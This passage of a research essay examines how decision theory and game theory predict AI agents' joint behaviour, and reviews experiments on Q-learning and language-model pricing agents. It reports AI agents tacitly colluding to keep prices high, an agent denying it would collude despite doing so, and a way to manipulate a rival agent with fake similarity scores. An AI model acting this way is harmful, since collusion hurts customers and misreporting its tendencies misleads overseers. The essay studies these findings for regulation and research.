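An observer may be able to forecast players who can't forecast each other. Foster and Young illustrate this with *fictitious play*, a simple learning rule in which each player assumes the other will keep choosing each action as often as in the past, and plays the best reply. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach those of the Nash equilibrium, even though neither player randomizes. Someone who wants only the averages can therefore use the equilibrium and ignore the learning. In some larger games, fictitious play never converges. Nachbar notes that the players can then follow cycles that are obvious to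 an outside analyst but that they never notice themselves.

Foster and Young's players are also at a disadvantage because they see only each other's moves, not each other's prizes. A designer could fix this by publishing the prizes. A and B could then work out the equilibrium of matching pennies before the first round. Publishing the prizes would change the structure around the agents but not how they reason.

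A strict maximiser with no ties always makes the same move after the same record of play, so a researcher who can test A and B separately could also simulate their match. The impossibility theorems therefore don't prevent researchers from predicting play from single-agent tests. But the number of possible records grows from about a million after ten rounds to about a trillion after twenty, so testing is practical only if the agent responds to something much shorter than the full record. A fictitious player, for example, responds only to how often its opponent has shown heads.

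## Whether the outcome depends on which decision theory the agents follow

Foster and Young's players could learn about each other only from past moves. Two sellers running the same model have some evidence about each other even before the first round, because a seller about to choose the high price has reason to think its copy will too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this evidence should affect a seller's choice.

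Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an action by what it would cause. The seller cannot affect its copy's price, so it treats that price as fixed. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action by how well things are likely to go given that it takes that action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as choosing the action that would be the best news for the agent to learn it had taken.

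In the pricing table, a causal seller prices low, because low earns 1 more whatever the copy does. It does so even if it is certain that the copy will match it. An evidential seller that thinks the copy will match it with probability $q$ compares

$$\text{high: } 3q \qquad \text{low: } 4(1-q)+q=4-3q$$

and prices high if $q$ is above 2/3. When $q$ is 0.9, high is worth 2.7 and low 1.3. When $q$ is 0.5, the seller's choice carries no information about the copy's, and low wins by 1 as before.

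This is the *twin prisoner's dilemma*. In the same market with the same payoffs, two causal sellers earn 1 each, while two evidential sellers with a high enough $q$ earn 3 each. The case clearly shows that a group outcome can follow from the members' decision theory. It also shows that we can't derive the outcome from the game and the agents' rationality without first saying which theory counts as rational.

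Causal theorists point out that pricing high gives up 1 for nothing, since the copy's price stays what it was. Evidential theorists point out that their sellers end up richer. (Supporters of *functional decision theory* also price high, on the ground that one computation produces both choices, so the link between them is logical and not just a correlation.)

The outcome depends on $q$ as well as on the decision theory. If one evidential seller puts $q$ at 0.9 and its rival puts it at 0.5, the first seller prices high and earns nothing, while its rival earns 4.

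### When a copy's choice is evidence

Being an exact copy does not guarantee a high $q$. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a seller knows that its model prices high on half of all runs, its own run and its copy's run are like two separate coin tosses, and $q$ is 0.5. Now suppose the seller knows only that the model prices high on either 95% or 5% of runs, and thinks these equally likely. Because the seller is uncertain about its own tendency, its choice is good evidence of which rate is true, and $q$ is about 0.9.

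Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on conflict between AI systems, uses a similar point, known as the *tickle defence*, to argue that the two theories rarely disagree in everyday life. Confident job candidates act boldly and also impress interviewers. But a candidate who already knows he is nervous, and acts boldly only because boldness is correlated with success, learns nothing new about his demeanour by doing so. Acting boldly may still make the interviewer think well of him, but a causal theorist can accept that as a reason to do it. The defence works less well for two deterministic copies in the same situation, because they will act the same way however well each knows itself.

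### Equilibria for linked choices

Nash equilibrium assumes that a player can change its own strategy while everyone else's stays the same. Several theorists have replaced this assumption.

Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, tried to show that cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma can be rational. In a *dependency equilibrium*, the players' actions may be correlated, and no action that a player might take does worse than another, given what taking it indicates about the other players. Here is one for the pricing table:

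| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Seller prices low | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A seller that prices high meets a high price two times in three and expects $3\times\tfrac23=2$. A seller that prices low meets a high price one time in three and expects $4\times\tfrac13+1\times\tfrac23=2$. Neither action is better, so the probabilities are in equilibrium.

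The sellers are also in a dependency equilibrium if both are certain to price low. The same is true if both are certain to price high, provided that a seller that considered pricing low would take this as a sign that its rival would price low too. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, show that when two players have two actions each, the equations for dependency equilibria have a curve of solutions, and that the Nash equilibria are the solutions with no correlation. Spohn observes that mutual cooperation is the best of these equilibria for the players, but one still needs a reason to expect them to reach it. Harsanyi and Selten had the same difficulty with Nash equilibria.

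The sellers' choices can be correlated without the sellers affecting each other. In *From Nash to Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn distinguishes the players' actions, which the game requires to be causally independent, from their decisions. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* suggests that a common cause could link the players' beliefs. For two copies of a model, that cause might be their training. The paper also raises the objection that decision models treat a choice as an intervention from outside, which would cut its link to earlier causes. Accepting this objection more or less means accepting causal decision theory.

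Causal agents can also cooperate in one round if they can read each other's code. In *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then acts. Suppose a seller submits "price high if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise price low". If its rival submits the same program, both earn 3. If the rival submits anything else, it faces a low price and earns at most 1. So neither gains by switching. This reasoning is entirely causal, because changing one program changes what the other does.

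Such a program is brittle, since one extra space in the rival's code would end cooperation. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust one. With a small probability, say 0.05, it prices high at once. Otherwise it runs the rival's program against itself and copies the result. The 0.05 chance at each step ensures that the simulations eventually stop, after about 20 on average when two such programs meet, and both then price high. A rival that always prices low earns only

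$$0.05\times 4+0.95\times 1=1.15$$

Full access to another agent's code is rare, so Oesterheld and four co-authors asked in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) how little agents need to know about each other to cooperate. In their example, each player submits a threshold, sees a noisy measure of the difference between the two thresholds, and cooperates if that measure is below its own threshold. Two players with thresholds of 1 always cooperate, because their thresholds are equal and the noise is between 0 and 1.

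Suppose one seller lowers its threshold to 0.9. It now prices low 20% of the time, but the gap between the thresholds also causes its rival to price low 10% of the time. The seller gains 0.2 by undercutting and loses 0.3 through its rival's lower prices, so it averages 2.9 instead of 3. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves a folk theorem for such games, so a similarity signal makes cooperation possible without ruling out worse equilibria.

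### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues wanted a theory of agents that have to discover how similar they are. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment, including the other agents in it. Their *embedded* agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes both the environment and the agent itself. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and updates its beliefs on both. It then follows evidential decision theory, choosing the action whose expected results are best conditional on taking that action. Meulemans and colleagues chose this rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because today's AI models also predict actions and observations together.

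Two agents are *functionally similar* if learning one's strategy gives information about the other's. Agents may be similar because they came from the same model, or because they separately found the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the prior probability of a pair of strategies with the probability the pair would have if the two strategies were independent. Suppose a seller thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it runs strategy A, a 0.5 chance that its rival does, and a 0.4 chance that both do. If the strategies were independent, the chance that both run A would be 0.25, so the degree of similarity is $\ln(0.4/0.25)$, or about 0.47. If the degree of similarity is zero for every pair, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

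They defined two equilibria for such agents:

- In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices go with other agents' choices, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.
- In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also share one method of working out what others would do if they themselves acted differently.

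The main theorem of Meulemans and colleagues covers the same kind of repeated game as Kalai and Lehrer's. If each agent's prior contains a grain of truth and assigns nonzero probability to every possible history, play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. Further conditions are needed for it to reach an embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues also showed that suitable priors exist, by extending the reflective-oracle construction and building an alternative to it.

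One of their examples shows how much depends on the prior. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that it is, and otherwise thinks the other's strategy is a random draw from the same list as its own. Suppose both price low for a while, and let $m$ be the prior probability that a strategy from the list would have done so. The probability that the rival is a copy is now

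$$s=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m}$$

With the payoffs in the pricing table, pricing high is better once $s$ is above 1/3. (The earlier figure was 2/3 because $q$ also counts the times when an unrelated rival happens to match.)

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, both sellers start by pricing low. Suppose half the strategies on the list, by weight, price low in the first round, half of those do so again in the second, and half of those again in the third. After three rounds $m$ is 0.125 and $s$ has risen to 0.47, so both sellers price high from then on. But if half the weight is on strategies that never price high against a rival that prices low, $s$ never exceeds about 0.18, and both sellers price low forever, even though they have the same payoffs and decision theory as the sellers in the first case.

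Meulemans and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be large, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, and simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. That argument seems incomplete. A copy may well be more likely than any particular different agent, but there are a great many different agents, and their combined probability could still be higher.

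### An individual theory or a new game theory?

Someone who thinks the system's behaviour follows from each agent's decision theory can cite much of this as support. In the example, each agent's decision rule and prior are enough to derive every price, without any reference to the group. If the agents followed causal rather than evidential decision theory and nothing else changed, they would set low prices forever.

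But two evidential agents can also keep pricing low. Suppose each believes that if it priced high, the other would still price low. Both then price low and never test the belief, and this too is a subjective embedded equilibrium. Ruling it out requires specifying how the agents' choices are actually correlated and assuming that the agents agree about it. Embedded equilibrium does this with the kind of assumption the game-theoretic view requires, a probability distribution that Meulemans and colleagues take as given from outside. The distribution could come, for example, from kinship between organisms or from a designer who makes agents play against themselves.

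So which decision theory the agents follow can change the outcome, as an individualist would expect, but in most games we still have to assume that the agents' expectations match. An individualist can again reply that such assumptions are only beliefs.

### Bargaining between unlike agents

DiGiovanni doubts that evidential or functional reasoning would keep advanced AI systems out of conflict. Like Torges, he points out that bargaining agents, unlike the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, may want different agreements.

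Agents that are copies of each other would still have this problem. In the earlier example, agreement A gives one agent 6 and the other 2, while agreement B gives each agent 3. Suppose each agent is sure that the other will make the corresponding choice. If each insists on its own favourite, or each gives way to the other's, they choose different agreements and get nothing. They would do better with a shared rule such as "take the more equal agreement", but being sure that the other will reason alike does not tell them which rule to use.

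He also argues that two agents can follow the same decision theory without sharing a *decision procedure*. They may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts, and each of these weakens the link between their choices. He does not expect capable agents to converge on one best way to bargain, because what works depends on whom an agent has been bargaining with. In Aumann's game of chicken, a player does better by pushing on if the other player yields with probability above 2/3. If two agents each estimate that probability at 0.7, perhaps because both trained against timid opponents, both will push on and crash.

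Some people expect evidential agents to outcompete causal ones, which would make agents more alike. DiGiovanni replies that causal agents can get the same benefits by making commitments in advance, and that some training methods favour causal behaviour. On the other side, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. But models with the same attitude could still bargain differently. DiGiovanni's objections are strongest for agents from different developers and weaker for two copies of one model. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and rejects only some of the reasons people give for expecting this.

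### How language models play against their copies

Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models nearly always defect in a single round of a social dilemma when nobody mentions the players' similarity, with or without step-by-step reasoning. So in practice, running on the same model as one's opponent is not enough to produce cooperation.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, as a percentage, and asked them to maximise their own points. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player got 0. If the percentage is the chance that the other player copies the model's choice rather than choosing independently, cooperating earns more points on average above 50%. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated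 at 100%, and they reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

The other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, reasoning that both players would see that defection was dominant and choose it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in up to 70% of runs when the figure was 80%, but never when it was higher. The older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

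The models' written reasoning suggests that they did not cooperate out of generosity. They nearly always referred to their own payoffs and seldom to the total for both players. As the percentage rose, they more often argued that similar players will reach the same decision. When the payoff for cooperating was higher, the models cooperated at lower percentages, as the calculation predicts. More reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash switch more sharply from defecting to cooperating, close to the predicted 50%.

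Other results fit evidential reasoning less well. When the prompt described the same information as a percentage *difference*, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the prompt explained that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which give no evidence about anyone's strategy. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A seller that could invent a similarity score might therefore get a rival to set a high price and then undercut it.

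Similarity scores based on real behaviour gave mixed results. When Kundu and colleagues measured how often models agreed on very hard exam questions and told them the result, the models earned 1.02 on average, barely more than they would have earned from mutual defection. With scores from moral questions, they earned 1.73. When the models instead judged their similarity from each other's exam answers and explanations, they overestimated it compared with the measured agreement and earned 1.62.

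Whether a model cooperates seems to depend more on whether it expects the other player to make the same choice than on whether it thinks the other player is itself. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) found that models changed their contributions to a common pool when they were told they were playing against themselves. Za, Panos and Čuhel then separated the two explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using over 200,000 decisions by seven models. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy whose choices matched.

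Similarity can also matter when nobody mentions it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compared 276 pairs of models across eight games and found that pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more, even after allowing for differences in performance. This correlation does not show that any of the models reasoned about being similar.

Testing agents individually can predict much of what happens in a single round. At a stated similarity of 100%, Gemini 3 Flash always cooperated and GPT-5.4 mini always defected, so if the two met under that prompt, GPT should earn 3 and Gemini nothing. Za and colleagues also forecast a model's choices in new scenarios from only 5 to 10 test scenarios, and their forecasts explained about half of the variation on average.

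Cooperation in repeated games is harder to trace to a particular decision theory. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on foundation models consistently settled on cooperating in simple social dilemmas when they planned ahead optimally. They attribute this to agents inferring from their partners' behaviour that the partners are similar to them. In a repeated market, however, two copies of an agent might also keep prices high because each expects the other to punish undercutting, and a causal agent would respond to that threat as readily as an evidential agent would.

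## Why pricing agents end up charging high prices

How well that threat works depends on how much the sellers care about later rounds. Economists measure this with a *discount factor*, $\delta$, the weight a seller gives to profit in the next round compared with the same profit now. (It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.) Suppose both sellers in the pricing table price high until someone undercuts, and price low forever after that. If nobody undercuts, each seller's stream of 3s is worth

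$$3+3\delta+3\delta^2+\dots=\frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A seller that undercuts gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth $4+\delta/(1-\delta)$. Staying high is at least as good when

$$3\ge 4(1-\delta)+\delta,\quad\text{which means}\quad \delta\ge\tfrac13$$

The threat is credible, because once the rival has switched to the low price for good, pricing low is the best reply. So two sellers that care only about their own profit can keep prices high without any agreement. (A known final round would undo this. Nobody could punish undercutting in that round, so both would price low in it, which removes the reason to price high in the round before, and so on back to the start.)

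*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* gives a general rule: the threshold for the discount factor is the one-round gain from undercutting, divided by the gap between the undercutter's profit and the competitive profit. Here it is $(4-3)/(4-1) = 1/3$. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, the best reply to a price of 1.92 raises a seller's profit from 33.8 to about 41.2, and punishment then lowers it to 22.3, so the threshold is about 0.39. A firm that changes its prices every day should have a discount factor very close to 1, well above this threshold.

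Pricing low in every round is still an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, because a seller that raised its price alone would gain nothing later. The sellers could also take turns undercutting each other, so that each averages 2 per round. The seller whose turn it is to price high gets 0 in that round and 4 in the next, so continuing to take turns is worth $4\delta/(1-\delta^2)$ to it. If it prices low instead, and both sellers then price low forever, it gets $1/(1-\delta)$. Taking turns is at least as good when $4\delta\ge 1+\delta$, which again means $\delta\ge 1/3$.

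The *folk theorem* generalises these examples. If a pattern of play gives each seller a higher average payoff than it can guarantee itself (here 1), and the sellers are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces the same average payoffs. Individual incentives can therefore explain why high prices last, but they explain low prices and rotas equally well. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call this "an existence theory, not a selection theory".

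When the sellers are software, which equilibrium they reach, if any, depends on their learning rule, the procedure that turns past results into the next price.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

The best-known experiment on this is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their sellers used *Q-learning*, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation and pricing well afterwards. The situation includes the prices both sellers charged recently. After each round, the program updates one entry:

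$$\text{new}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{old}+\alpha\,(\text{profit}+\delta\times\text{best estimate in the next situation})$$

For example, let $\delta$ be 0.95, so that earning 3 forever is worth 60 and earning 1 forever is worth 20. Let the learning rate $\alpha$ be 0.1. Both sellers priced high last round, and the program values undercutting at 60. It undercuts and earns 4, but its best estimate for the new situation is only 25, because the rival usually retaliates. The entry falls to

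$$0.9\times 60+0.1\times(4+0.95\times 25)\approx 56.8$$

If this happens often enough, the program rates undercutting as worse than pricing high and undercuts only when it experiments. It has no concept of a rival and treats the other seller's price as one more fact about the situation, as the individualist view says an agent can treat other agents.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. Prices usually settled somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the one-round Nash price. When one seller undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. With three or four sellers, collusion fell but remained substantial. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the original code in another programming language and confirmed both the high profits and the price cuts in response to undercutting.

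The punishment mattered to Calvano and colleagues because economists call high prices collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment keeps them high. An earlier study had found that Q-learning sellers restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such sellers can't punish anyone, so they probably raised prices because they had failed to learn what was profitable.

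Later researchers have raised the same doubt about Q-learning in general. According to Lee's summary, some found that seemingly collusive prices can come from too little experimentation, and others that they come from the structure of the learning rule. In an extreme case, two identical programs without randomness try new prices in step, so neither ever learns what happens when only one of them cuts its price. Q-learning is also slow. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, which is longer than most firms could wait.

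Other learning rules usually lead to competitive prices, at least in a harsher market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning programs in such a market, against one another and against copies of themselves, for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings that excluded one program, UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Two copies of UCB, which favours options whose value is still uncertain, stayed close to the highest price allowed. All these sellers faced the same customers and payoffs, so the difference in prices came from their learning rules.

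### High prices without punishment

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that prices can stay high even when sellers don't threaten each other and don't fail to maximise their profits. Economists have usually held that one or the other is required. In the paper's model, one seller installs a *no-regret* program, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. A second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it.

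A simplified case shows how this can keep prices high. Production is free, a customer will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The second seller draws its price at random each round, so that for any $p$ between 0.37 and 1, its price is above $p$ with probability $0.37/p$. If the learner charges $p$, it expects to earn

$$p\times\frac{0.37}{p}=0.37$$

whatever $p$ is. A slight change to the odds makes a price near 1 the learner's best choice, so the learner settles there. The second seller then gets the sale whenever it draws a lower price, which also earns it about 0.37 a round. Customers pay 0.74 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to 0. Numerical work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also points to prices of at least about 0.74 of the monopoly level.

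The second seller never reacts to anything, so it can't be threatening the learner. The second seller could earn more in any one round by charging just under 1, but if it always did that, the learner would start undercutting it. Even if one calls that a threat, the learner has no rule for punishing anyone and would undercut only because doing so is more profitable at the time.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that a regulator could still catch the second seller. A seller has *calibrated regret* if it would have earned more by charging a different price in all the rounds where it charged a particular one. The second seller has a lot of it, because whenever it charged 0.5, it could have charged 0.99 and still made the sale. If neither seller has calibrated regret in the long run, prices must be competitive. This is one of the few results that derive the group's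 outcome from a property of each agent. But both sellers must lack calibrated regret, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show how much can change when only one does.

Sellers can also end up with high prices by ignoring each other. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study *oblivious* sellers, which estimate demand from their own prices and sales as if they had no competitors. In one of their markets, a seller charging $p_1$ against a rival charging $p_2$ sells

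$$2.5-p_1+0.4\,p_2$$

units, plus some noise. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, the seller loses only 0.6 units for each unit it adds to its price, because its rival's increase sends some customers back. It concludes that customers care less about price than they do, and charges $2.5/(2\times 0.6)\approx 2.08$, which is exactly what a cartel would charge. If the prices vary independently, each seller measures the true loss of 1, and both end up at the competitive price of 1.56.

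Whether the prices vary independently depends on how much the sellers experiment. With a standard amount of experimentation that fades over time, three simulations with the same settings ended near the competitive price, near the cartel price and between the two. With steady experimentation, prices became competitive. Wu and Zeevi also showed that a seller earns more by taking its rivals' prices into account, whatever the others do. This route to high prices should therefore disappear if firms choose their software sensibly. Prices can also move together because both sellers use the same language model. Cao and Hu (2026) analyse this case in *LLM Collusion*.

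### Price wars in the plans of language-model sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds because they are already trained. In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, and each market had two GPT-4 sellers. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of market history and the notes it had written to itself in the previous round.

The first prompt repeated the profit goal and also warned against "actions which undermine profitability". The second mentioned undercutting and also invited "risky or aggressive options". Both prompts led to prices above the one-round Nash level of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were higher with the first, which also led to profits close to the monopoly level.

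Garra found the same difference between the prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1, but prices were lower. 76% of markets ended above the Nash price with the first prompt, compared with 29% with the second. Wording had a similar effect on GPT-4 in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The two bidders each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when told that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

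To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for mentions of price wars. Most mentions were about avoiding one, and more of them came from agents with the first prompt. They then rewound the markets to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 such trials, the agent's price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

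This is good evidence that the plans affect prices. The effect is small, though, compared with the 0.22 by which even the lower-priced markets exceeded the Nash level. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war. The added sentence raised prices less under the first prompt, so Fish and colleagues suggest that this prompt may make agents avoid price wars even when their plans don't mention them.

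Folk-theorem strategies also require sellers to punish undercutting when it happens. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With the first prompt, an agent's price fell by 0.103 for each unit its rival had cut, and 0.484 of any change in its own price carried over to the next round. If a rival cut its price permanently, the agent would therefore eventually follow by

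$$\frac{0.103}{1-0.484}\approx 0.2$$

of the cut. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 and one moves to 1.66 for good. The other would drift down to about 1.87, and the undercutter would earn about 39 a round instead of 34. If agents reacted to large cuts as they did to the small ones in the data, undercutting would have paid indefinitely.

So these agents seem to have kept prices high because they expected more retaliation than they would have met, and they could have learned this only by undercutting for longer. The high prices were probably not an equilibrium sustained by real punishment. As the game-theoretic view requires, this explanation depends largely on an assumption about what agents expect of one another.

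DeepSeek sellers may be different. Garra's estimates imply that they would eventually match about 95% of a permanent price cut and would get halfway in around eight rounds. That would reduce the undercutter's profit to about 30, which should deter a patient seller. But most of his markets had already settled by the rounds he measured, so the estimates may reflect how rarely prices changed more than how sellers reacted.

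A model's answers to questions about collusion are a poor guide to its behaviour. GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it might lead a merchant to collude with other sellers.

### The deployment interface

An agent's *deployment interface* is what it sees, what it may output and how often it decides. Bichler and colleagues compared two main kinds. In the first, based on the design of Fish and colleagues, the agent sees the full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and names one price every round. In the second, the agent decides only every 25 or 50 rounds. It sees a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices, and it outputs a probability for each possible price. The software then draws prices from those probabilities until the next decision.

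In the market where the cheapest seller gets every sale, two agents with the first interface kept prices high, and customers received 15% of the total gains from trade. With the second interface, prices fell close to the competitive level and customers received 95%. The two set-ups also had different prompts, so this comparison alone can't show which difference mattered.

The researchers therefore started from the first interface and changed it piece by piece, in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the one-round Nash price and 1 the monopoly price:

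| Change to the interface | Effect on prices |
|---|---|
| Agent outputs probabilities instead of one price | stayed at the monopoly level |
| Agent sees fewer past rounds | did not fall |
| Agent does not see its rival's prices | roughly halved |
| Agent sees a summary instead of the full record | roughly halved |
| Both of the last two changes | fell further |
| The whole second interface, deciding every 50 rounds | 0.13 |

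The information an agent saw therefore mattered much more than how it stated its price. Each row is based on only five runs, some of which varied widely, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The agents' notes are consistent with this pattern. When agents had the full record and could see rival prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, compared with 3–6% when they saw only a summary of their own results.

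Wu and Zeevi's statistical sellers used data on rivals' prices to measure demand correctly, which helped make the market competitive. These language models often used such data to reason about how a rival would react to a price cut, and this helped keep prices high. A regulator therefore can't tell whether sharing price data helps customers without knowing what kind of software will use it.

### Patience, partners and the number of sellers

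*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested the effect of the discount factor by stating one in each seller's prompt. The sellers ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 charged 22% more than the one-round Nash price. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0, which should make only the current round matter, charged almost exactly the Nash price. A pair with one seller of each kind charged 10% more than the Nash price.

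These results fit the theory well. Fish and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 that early profit is better than late profit left the average price almost unchanged, at 1.685 instead of 1.689. This need not contradict the other results, because an agent can prefer early profit and still have a discount factor far above 0.39. The instruction also made the agents 1.7 times more likely to discuss price wars in their plans.

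Information should matter too, because nobody can punish a price cut without noticing it. If a rival detects undercutting with probability $\rho$, the threshold for the pricing table becomes

$$\delta\ge\frac{1}{1+2\rho}$$

This is 1/3 when detection is certain, as before, and rises to 0.83 when $\rho$ is 0.1. In the experiment, removing one seller's access to its rival's past prices reduced the markup over the Nash price from 22% to 7%. That fits the formula, but Bichler and colleagues also found that agents reason less about a rival they can't see, which could explain the same result.

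More sellers should also make high prices harder to sustain. With four sellers, undercutting takes customers from three rivals, and the threshold in this market rises from about 0.39 to about 0.56. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that collusion broke up as the number of patient sellers grew, with markups of 36% for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But it measured all of these from the two-seller Nash price of 1.47, and the Nash price itself falls as sellers join. Recalculating the benchmarks from the same demand formula gives a different picture:

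| Sellers | Average price | One-round Nash price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, but prices stayed well above the competitive level. Prices were about 23% above the four-seller Nash price with four sellers, and about 15% above the five-seller Nash price with five. Prices never settled with five sellers, and the 15% figure is based on the lowest price in the final round.

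Differences between the sellers' software had mixed effects on prices. Pairing the DeepSeek seller with a Q-learning program kept prices within 2–8% of the Nash level. Pairing it with a smaller DeepSeek model hardly changed the price, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead on price.

Lee also found leaders and followers in his four-seller markets. Gemini led by opening with the highest price, and the others priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so punishment is again too rare to explain much about the high prices. In mixed markets, Gemini earned less than Claude, and Claude earned less than DeepSeek. GPT earned the least of all, and every market with two GPT sellers failed to settle.

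Bichler and colleagues saw a similar division of roles between two agents built on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. They paired an agent that named a single price from the full record with one that set probabilities from a summary. Prices could go up to 0.36, and competitive prices were at most about 0.13. When both agents could see each other's prices, the first stayed at 0.36 for the last 100 rounds. The second matched that price in two-thirds of those rounds and priced one step lower in the rest. It won every sale in the rounds where it priced lower, and 66% of the profit overall.

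When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, prices moved in cycles. The first agent raised its price, and the second found that it could still sell at higher prices, so it raised its own while staying below the first. The first then briefly undercut it to win back customers before raising its price again. The average price fell to 0.26, still about twice the competitive level. Hiding prices therefore lowered them less in this market than the five-run comparisons would suggest. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the results may not be typical.

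### Whether the interface is part of the environment

An individualist can accept all of these findings by treating what a seller sees and how often it decides as part of its environment. A shopkeeper who checks a competitor's prices every morning will price differently from one who reads a monthly summary of her own sales, and explaining the difference doesn't require a separate theory of how sellers behave as a group.

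Bichler and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They wrote a short formula for the agent that decides every 25 rounds. The formula keeps most of its previous probabilities, shifts some weight towards prices that recently made money, and rarely tries prices much above its current favourite. It contains no model of the rival. When the formula replaced the agent in 70 simulated markets, its final price differed from the agent's by only 0.02 on average, so one seller's rule and its feedback were enough to reproduce that seller's side of the market. But the researchers had fitted the formula to markets with the same kinds of opponent, so its success doesn't show that tests of the agent alone would have been enough. The formula also doesn't describe the agents that see rival prices every round, which are the ones that keep prices high.

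The effect of the prompts is harder to explain with decision theory alone. Fish and colleagues used two prompts that gave agents the same goal, options and customers, and both groups had the information that undercutting sells more. Expected utility theory gives them no obvious reason to price differently. An individualist can say that the wording changed what the agents paid attention to. This is a good explanation in terms of individuals, but it belongs to the psychology of language models rather than to a theory of rational choice.

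If a seller's environment includes its rival, the rival's environment also includes the seller, so nobody can fully describe either environment without knowing how the other seller will respond. A competition authority that tests a model under one prompt and against one opponent therefore learns little about how the model will behave under other prompts or against other opponents. Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole deployed system, including its prompt, memory and data, against a range of opponents.

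Supporters of the collective view need patterns that hold no matter which agents are selling, and pricing experiments have found few. Even the rule that more sellers mean lower prices has exceptions. Three DeepSeek sellers charged more than two did. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three agents with the full record averaged 0.26, while four stayed at the ceiling of 0.36.

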